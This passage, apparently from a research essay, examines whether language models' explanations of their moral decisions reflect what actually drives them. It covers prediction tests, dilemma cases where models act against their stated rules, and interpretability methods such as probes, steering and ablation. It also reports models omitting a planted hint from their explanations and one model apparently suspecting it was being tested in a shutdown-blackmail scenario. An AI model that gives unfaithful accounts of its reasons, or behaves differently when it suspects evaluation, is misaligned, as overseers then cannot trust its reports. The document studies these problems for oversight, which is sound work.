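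Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to assume that the answer will change in an altered case. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer sound settled. Better predictors benefited less. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash and by 11 or 12 for the three open predictors, so a skilled overseer may gain less than the averages suggest. Explanations also helped human predictors in Hong and Roth's study, though the questions were factual.

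### A model's own explanation and a stranger's

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help a predictor more than sensible explanations from other models. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family (GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, for example) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5).

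For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. In its explanation, GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, while Claude stressed that her salary was low for her age and education. In the altered case, she had more education and had been in the job for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they read that model's explanation, but were wrong when they read the other model's.

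This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information an outsider couldn't work out from the answer, but the amount is modest. With GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% from their own explanations and 31.7% from other models' explanations, so the other models' explanations provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Predictors mostly learned how a competent model would probably think about the case.

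With the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues could also compare explanations with full chains of thought. The explanations helped more with prediction, though they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. Young's results favor the chain of thought, because hints appeared mainly there. An overseer could reasonably use the explanation to predict the next decision and search the chain of thought for influences that shouldn't be there.

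Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but they don't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation, so their count includes some cases that were just hard. For the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models, stated confidence gave some indication of how much an explanation would help. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points when it reported high confidence and by 2.9 when it reported low confidence.

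### The rule against swerving

The gain was only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, the lowest of the seven datasets, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. The dilemmas are based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. For all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models, the explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4%, equivalent to accuracy falling from 70% to about 61%. A model's own explanation outperformed another model's by only 0.9 points.

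In one dilemma, the car is carrying four men towards a concrete barrier. It can go straight on and kill them, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing against a red signal. The two groups have the same mix of occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. Its explanation was that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving, and that pedestrians have special protection even when they cross illegally.

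Mayne and colleagues then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Both of GPT-5.2's reasons still applied, but this time it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 cited a principle of not actively harming people, but it also swerved once the sexes were reversed.

In the original dilemma, a rule against swerving and a preference for saving women lead to the same choice, so the choice can't show which of them the model followed. In the altered dilemma they lead to different choices, and the models chose as the preference predicts. The rule may still have some weight. An overseer could test this by putting four men in the car and four on the crossing, so that a preference for women wouldn't favor either choice. The overseer should also repeat each version many times, since Mayne and colleagues took one answer per case and a model that was close to indifferent could have switched by chance. Chance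 is less likely, though, because two models switched in the same direction.

### Why ethics might be hardest

The moral subject matter may not be the reason for the low gain. Mayne and colleagues warn that their datasets differ in difficulty and variety, and they had to build the altered dilemmas differently from the rest. The gain was similarly low on questions about social bias, at 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. They cite Matton and colleagues as finding less faithfulness on ethical issues, but those results don't clearly support this. All three models that Matton and colleagues tested scored higher for faithfulness on social bias than on medicine, where the scores were between 0.30 and 0.50.

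If ethics really is harder, one possible reason is that many dilemmas are close to ties. In a dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". Even an honest explanation can't make an arbitrary choice predictable. More thinking may not help much, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation makes moral verdicts only slightly more stable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that inconsistent answers limit the gain to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, far above what either model achieved. But those estimates cover all the datasets together, and the limit for dilemmas alone could be much lower.

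Models may also change principles from case to case. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) analysed more than 600 trolley problems. Advanced models appealed more to duties when the two sides were balanced and more to consequences when they weren't. The altered Moral Machine dilemmas keep the same kinds of people but change the number of each, which can make a balanced case unbalanced. Suppose a model refuses to swerve when three people would die either way, and explains that killing by action is wrong, but then swerves when five people are ahead and one is to the side. Someone relying on that explanation would predict the second decision wrongly, although the duty may well have decided the first. "When the numbers are equal, I don't swerve" would have been a better explanation, because it includes the condition under which the duty counts.

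A third possibility is that training rewards models for leaving some reasons out of their explanations. Developers train models not to discriminate by sex, and it is probably easier to remove sex from an explanation than from a choice. The gender swap looks like an example, but the wider evidence is weak. Mayne and colleagues checked whether changing a particular feature made highly misleading explanations more common. When models predicted income, changing education or occupation did, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. Among the dilemmas, those about social status were only about 1.1 times as likely as the others to produce such explanations. These figures are evidence against widespread concealment, but they don't exclude it. If a person's sex rarely changes a model's answer, concealment will also be rare and will barely affect an average.

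### High-minded reasons and what they show

Some researchers suspect that models have learned to sound moral without reasoning morally. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Other models then sorted more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which range from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules at stage 4, to universal principles.

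| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | about 20% |

The stage hardly varied with the dilemma, the wording of the prompt or the size of the model. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They argue that a system whose answers look the same for different problems isn't reasoning about those problems.

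The conclusion doesn't follow from the uniform stages. A stage is one number from 1 to 6, and two answers at stage 5 can weigh different facts and reach opposite verdicts. A philosopher who argued from principle about both the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem would get the same stage twice, which wouldn't show that she hadn't thought about either. It's also unclear why a model trained on a large amount of adult writing should pass through the same stages as a growing child.

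Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because preference training rewards talk of rights and dignity, and Kohlberg's top stages are defined by such talk. As a partial control, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that had less of this training and that they describe as scoring lower. But by their own figures its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size.

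Their comparison of reasons with actions is more relevant to an overseer. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other, and found 0.61. For example, suppose the care robot makes 100 decisions. It cites her health in 50 and notifies the doctor in 40 of those. It cites her freedom in the other 50 and accepts the refusal in 40 of those. If reasons and actions were unrelated, we would expect each of the four combinations 25 times. Each actual count differs from 25 by 15, so χ² = 4 × 15² / 25 = 36, and for a table of this size V = √(χ²/n) = √(36/100) = 0.6. An association like the one Kasat and colleagues found can therefore leave about 20 of 100 decisions in which the action doesn't match the reason.

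Even a perfect association (a score of 1) wouldn't show that the reasons produced the actions, because the "rationalisation engine" that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues worried about could also achieve it.

Some models gave reasons that didn't match their choices. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that seemed closer to stage 3 or 4. This could be a warning sign, but it's hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and someone can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it in the shop with reasoning from any stage. A mismatch would be easier to trust if, as with GPT-5.2, the model stated a rule and then didn't follow it in a case the rule plainly covers.

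### The same verdict on different grounds

An AI model can reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 short cases and, in most categories of case, choose their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as most of the human judges in 88% to 89% of cases.

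In one case, someone is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. The same difference appeared across the cases about duties and excuses, where people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%) and the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). People also cited promises much more often than the models did.

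An altered case could show whether the difference matters. If the driver says "No, because this car is red", anyone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant should reject this one too. A judge who objected to the theft would no longer have that reason, and might excuse the driver or find another objection. Machidon and colleagues didn't run such tests, and they treat the grounds a model chooses as what it expresses, which may not be what caused its verdict.

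People also disagree with each other about grounds nearly as much as they disagree with models. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles two judges both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. On duties, the average overlap was 0.235 between a person and a model and 0.265 between two people. On everyday wrongs, it was 0.350 and 0.420. The leading models overlapped with each other much more, at 0.478 on duties and 0.687 on everyday wrongs. If a clinic asks three different models to check its robot's reasons, their answers may therefore be closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

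### A prediction that comes true for the wrong reason

Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related cases. Others distinguish faithfulness from predictive usefulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) classes prediction tests as measures of usefulness and warns that a language model acting as predictor can ignore the explanation. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a broader criticism by Parcalabescu and Frank, that existing faithfulness tests measure the consistency of a model's outputs, not its internal workings.

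An explanation can predict perfectly and still be false. Suppose the pharmacy puts a red label on every medicine that is dangerous to miss, and the care robot has learned to message the doctor whenever a patient refuses a medicine with a red label. The robot explains, "I report refusals of dangerous medicines." A nurse who could predict 70% of its decisions before reading this now predicts all of them. The gain is 1, the highest possible, even though the robot doesn't consider danger. If the pharmacy runs out of labels and sends insulin in a plain box, the nurse will wrongly predict that the robot will report a refusal.

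Realistic altered cases can't expose this, because the dangerous medicines in them have red labels. Mayne and colleagues chose real records to avoid impossible patients, so features that always occur together in the records also occur together in their cases. Matton and colleagues' method of changing one feature at a time would produce a box of insulin without a red label. An overseer can therefore use realistic cases to estimate how well an explanation will predict decisions under ordinary conditions, and artificial cases to separate causes that normally coincide.

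An explanation can also be true without helping anyone predict the model's decisions. GPT-5.2's statement that its choice was arbitrary may have been true, but a predictor couldn't use it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether such an explanation is faithful. They suggest running the altered case many times and comparing the spread of answers with the uncertainty the model expressed. If the care robot says that a refusal was a toss-up, and that explanation is faithful, it should notify the doctor in about half of the repeated runs.

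The test with the plain box is harder to think of, because a nurse would try it only if she already suspected that the label affected the robot's decision, and the robot's explanation gives her no reason to suspect that.

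## Evidence from inside the model

An overseer with access to the care robot's model can look for the influence of the red label without testing the robot with a plain box of insulin. Before the model produces a word of a refusal, it computes lists of numbers, and the overseer may be able to tell from them whether danger, the label or the patient's freedom was active in the decision. In principle, this requires neither the robot's own account nor hundreds of repeated choices. Researchers can find many moral concepts in these numbers, but showing that one of them decided a case is much harder.

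### Probes, steering and ablation

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer changes this list using attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons. Researchers often look for a concept as a direction in the hidden state, meaning a pattern in which some numbers rise and others fall together.

A probe, like those in *Utility Engineering*, makes a prediction from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If a probe trained on some refusals can tell dangerous from harmless ones in new cases, the hidden state contains information about danger. A steering vector is a direction v that researchers add to the hidden state h, with some strength α, to see whether behaviour changes:

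h → h + αv.

Ablation removes something instead. Researchers can set a neuron to zero, replace a head's output with its average, or subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along a direction of length 1:

h → h − (h · v)v.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose one has just two, (2, 1), and the direction for danger is (0.6, 0.8). A probe along that direction gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with a strength of 1 changes the state to (2.6, 1.8), and the probe then gives 3. Ablation changes the original state to (0.8, −0.6), and the probe then gives 0.

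The probe shows only that the information is present. If steering makes the robot message the doctor more often, the direction can affect the decision. If ablation stops a message the robot would otherwise have sent, the model was relying on something the ablation removed.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

*Decoded but Unused* (2026) shows why the difference matters. It took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and described each act once sympathetically and once in condemning terms. It then compared Google's Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

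| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the wording | 92% | 97% |
| Shift towards "Yes" with sympathetic wording | 0.04 | 12.18 |

Before tuning, the model held the information about the wording but did not use it in its verdict. After tuning, ablating ten attention heads cut the shift (the change in the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No") from 12.18 to 5.04, while ablating ten random heads left it about the same.

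The untuned model may not have learned to answer questions, in which case almost nothing would have affected its output. Even so, an overseer who found "danger" with a probe couldn't conclude that danger affected the robot's choice.

### Neurons for care and sanctity

Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to Haidt's five moral foundations (they call purity "sanctity") and to a sixth, liberty. They wrote pairs of opposing statements, such as that one should always help a stranger in distress and that ignoring the stranger is acceptable. They counted a neuron as moral if it responded more strongly to the moral statement in at least 55% to 60% of pairs and the difference exceeded a small minimum.

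The neurons for care, sanctity and liberty were the clearest, while the signals for loyalty and fairness were more diffuse. Setting the care neurons to zero made some models write less empathetic replies. Doing the same to some sanctity neurons also made the text less coherent, because those neurons overlapped with the ones for punctuation and sentence structure.

The ablations are better evidence than the selection of neurons, because with 100 pairs, a neuron that responded at random would reach the 55% threshold about 18% of the time. But a less empathetic reply after an ablation doesn't show that the neuron handles care in particular, since damage to a more general ability could have the same effect.

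Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this possibility on attention heads in 14 open models. An attention head that affects how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to the moral content, to any judgement of conduct, or just to the word "morally". To tell these apart, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in a moral standard, in another standard such as prudence or good manners, or only in how good a thing or situation was. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 passed.

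In each model, the researchers had already found ten heads that changed its moral answers. These heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on pairs about other standards as on moral pairs (a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it). They were also important to moral verdicts on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark. Removing them reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

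The models therefore seem to use largely the same heads to classify a theft and a rude remark as wrong. An overseer who found that such a head affected the care robot's decision couldn't label that head "concern for her wellbeing". The models did distinguish the standards, and 81% to 92% of the time they named the one that the annotators had chosen. But when Liga and colleagues removed the direction for the moral category from eight models, the moral verdict usually weakened by only a few per cent.

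### Directions for particular values

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built probes for ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and rest, in six open models. For each value, they collected 800 short texts, half of them about the value, and had GPT-4o score every word from 0 to 6 for relevance. They trained the probes on these abstract texts, and the probes then detected the same values in stories, such as curiosity in a story about children deciphering a hidden diary.

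The probes also identified the matching value in written reasoning about decisions. This is weaker evidence, because reasoning based on equality often uses the vocabulary of equality.

Steering along the same directions changed which of two actions a model chose, mainly when both had been about equally likely. This is the expected pattern if steering adds a fixed amount to the score for one option. An amount that raises the chance of notifying the doctor from 50% to 73% would raise a 98% chance only to 99.3%. Steering the care robot towards freedom might therefore change what it does about a painkiller but leave its decision about insulin almost unchanged.

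### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to track character traits. To compute the vector for a trait, they average a model's hidden states over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that show its opposite. The position of a new hidden state along this vector indicates how strongly the trait is present.

According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), Chen and colleagues used these vectors to monitor and steer sycophancy, hallucination and harmful intent, to predict how fine-tuning would change a trait, and to flag training data likely to cause unwanted changes. Sycophancy would be worth monitoring in a care robot, because a robot that gives in to patients to please them can look like one that respects their freedom.

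A similar monitor by Nghiem and colleagues distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, including on kinds of data they hadn't used to build it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that the monitor detected significant drift at about the point in training when the model's responses became measurably worse. It would have given little extra warning to an overseer already testing those responses.

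Traits are also not quite the same as values. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model drifts from its usual character, but leaves profiles of preferences and values to future work.

### Predicting the side effects of training

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) applies the method behind persona vectors to values. It tests whether directions computed before training can predict how training a model towards one value changes its adherence to others.

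They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open base models towards one value at a time, using two training methods. They had enough data to compare both methods for 49 of the values. They then tested the trained models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. If a is the average score for adherence to a value before training and a′ the score afterwards, the effect G is

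G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

Suppose a model scores 0.40 for respecting a patient's freedom. If training it towards honesty raises the score to 0.55, G is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the gap between 0.40 and 1. If the score falls to 0.30, G is −0.10/0.40 = −0.25.

For each value, the base model wrote responses that supported it and responses that opposed it. Liu and colleagues used these to build several representations of the value, including a persona vector and an estimate of the direction in which training on the responses would push the hidden state. They then computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for each pair of values and compared the results with G.

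Similarity scores from the best representations based on hidden states had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects of training towards one value on another. The correlation was 0.05 for representations based on written descriptions of the values. No similarity score could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training may not be. For example, training towards honesty may affect freedom differently from how training towards freedom affects honesty.

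A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it could help a developer choose which side effects to test for first. Some of the improvement came from using examples rather than looking inside the model. Comparing only the text of the example responses also gave much better predictions than using descriptions, though not as good as those from hidden states.

Liu and colleagues also trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values, and then inserted a reply that violated those values into each version's conversations. Versions whose six values had more similar vectors were more likely to return to those values afterwards (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict this.

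These results concern what training does to a model. They don't show which value was active when the model made a particular choice.

### Objections to the labels and the tools

People or language models choose the examples that define a direction, so the direction may capture something else that the examples share. Liga and colleagues also examined features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state into a few learned parts. The features that separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically". *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) raises the same problem for steering. If a vector for duty and a vector for consequences change a model's answers in the same way, neither isolates the framework it is named after.

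The best reply is to build better controls, such as human-checked examples that differ only in the value, and vectors for rival values. These controls are practical, as Liga and colleagues showed, but they rule out only the alternatives that someone thought to test.

A value may also have no single location. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes moral concepts in 14 models as distributed and only partly separate. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that the direction for a dilemma between two moral foundations was partly a combination of their separate directions but mostly specific to the conflict. Separate probes for wellbeing and freedom could therefore miss much of how the care robot's model represents a refusal.

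A value may be spread across several directions, so researchers can remove several at once. In *Decoded but Unused*, removing four directions together at one layer eliminated 99% of the effect of the wording, while the most effective of 20 random sets of four eliminated 5%. Negative results remain hard to interpret. If the robot still messages the doctor after an overseer removes one direction for wellbeing, the value may have influenced it through another direction.

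The third worry is that steering creates behaviour that the model would never show by itself. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) warns that strong steering can push a model into unusual internal states and produce random text. A robot steered strongly towards freedom might accept someone's refusal of insulin, even though it would always report the refusal without steering.

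Ablation avoids adding a value that wasn't there, although it can also produce unusual states. Activation patching instead copies part of the hidden state from one run into another, so the copied numbers are ones the model produced itself. In *Decoded but Unused*, copying the state from the condemning version of a dilemma into the sympathetic one reproduced 89% of the difference in verdict, and copying in the other direction reproduced 52%. However, Makelov and colleagues have shown that patching can mislead by working through a pathway that is normally dormant. A result is more trustworthy when ablation and patching agree and the changes are small.

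### Stated moral reasons and internal causes

Few published studies compare a model's stated moral reason with the internal causes of the same decision. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) came close in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. They had models reason about moral cases in four steps, and another model scored how much each step drew on five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The main theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. In two open models, probes could partly predict each step's mix of theories from the model's hidden state.

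But the labels came from what the models wrote, so the probes link the hidden state to the stated reasoning without showing that the stated theory decided the case. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a related problem. At the end of a model's reasoning, its hidden state matched its stated reason well, but the probe may only have recovered the reason the model had just written.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn a hidden state into text and another to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude refused and gave an ethical justification. It never mentioned that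 the scenario might be a test, but the text generated from its hidden states suggested that it suspected this.

The suspicion may have caused the refusal, or Claude may have refused on ethical grounds while also suspecting a test. The generated text can't show which, because it shows at most what the hidden state contained. To find out, an overseer would need to remove the suspicion from the hidden state and see whether Claude still refused. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that such text sometimes includes false details, though its general theme is usually right.

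Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran a test of this general kind, but on reasoning puzzles rather than moral choices. A sentence attributed to an expert named a wrong answer, and three open models then gave that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. No model mentioned the expert in more than 6.4% of its explanations. To test whether the explanation still drew on the expert's hint internally, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed, removed the direction for the hint from the hidden state, and measured whether the start of the explanation changed.

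The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, at about 0.3% of the effect of changing the hint itself. It was larger than the effect of a random direction, but when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction in the same way, that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A fourth model passed one version of the test, but there the edits along the real direction were much larger than those in the controls. It remains unclear whether the explanations used the hint.

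### The missing experiment

A moral version should start with a model whose reasons the researchers already know. They could train one copy of the care robot's model to notify the doctor when a refusal is dangerous and another to do so late in the evening, much as Plunkett and colleagues trained arbitrary weights into models. For each copy, they would then:

- fit directions for danger, freedom and the hour on one set of refusals, after people had checked that the examples differed only in the intended feature;
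- record the robot's decisions on new refusals and ask for its reasons;
- repeat each decision with one direction removed at a time;
- compare the result with the removal of a direction fitted to scrambled labels, keeping the size of the edit the same.

The evening copy might produce these invented results for a blood-pressure tablet refused at half past nine:

| Direction removed | Chance of notifying |
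|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Danger | 86% |
| Freedom | 91% |
| Hour | 35% |
| Hour, with scrambled labels | 84% |

Removing the direction for the hour lowers the chance of refusal by 55 points, while removing the scrambled direction lowers it by only 6. If the robot says it put her health first, its explanation is unfaithful. The researchers could count how often the stated reason matched the direction with the largest effect over several hundred refusals.

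They could then test whether the explanation draws on the cause, as Eftekharizadeh did, by keeping the message to the doctor fixed and changing only the direction for the hour. The test matters because a robot might guess the right reason from the circumstances, and such guesses could be wrong in an unusual case.

An overseer would have no grounds to trust the method on an ordinary model if it couldn't find the reasons that researchers had trained into these copies. If it could find them, its results might also help train models to give better explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), two open models learned to describe the results of activation patching on themselves, and each described its own results better than the other model could. A clinic that rents a closed model can't run any of these tests itself, so it would need the developer to run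 them or to give an outside auditor access to the model's internals.
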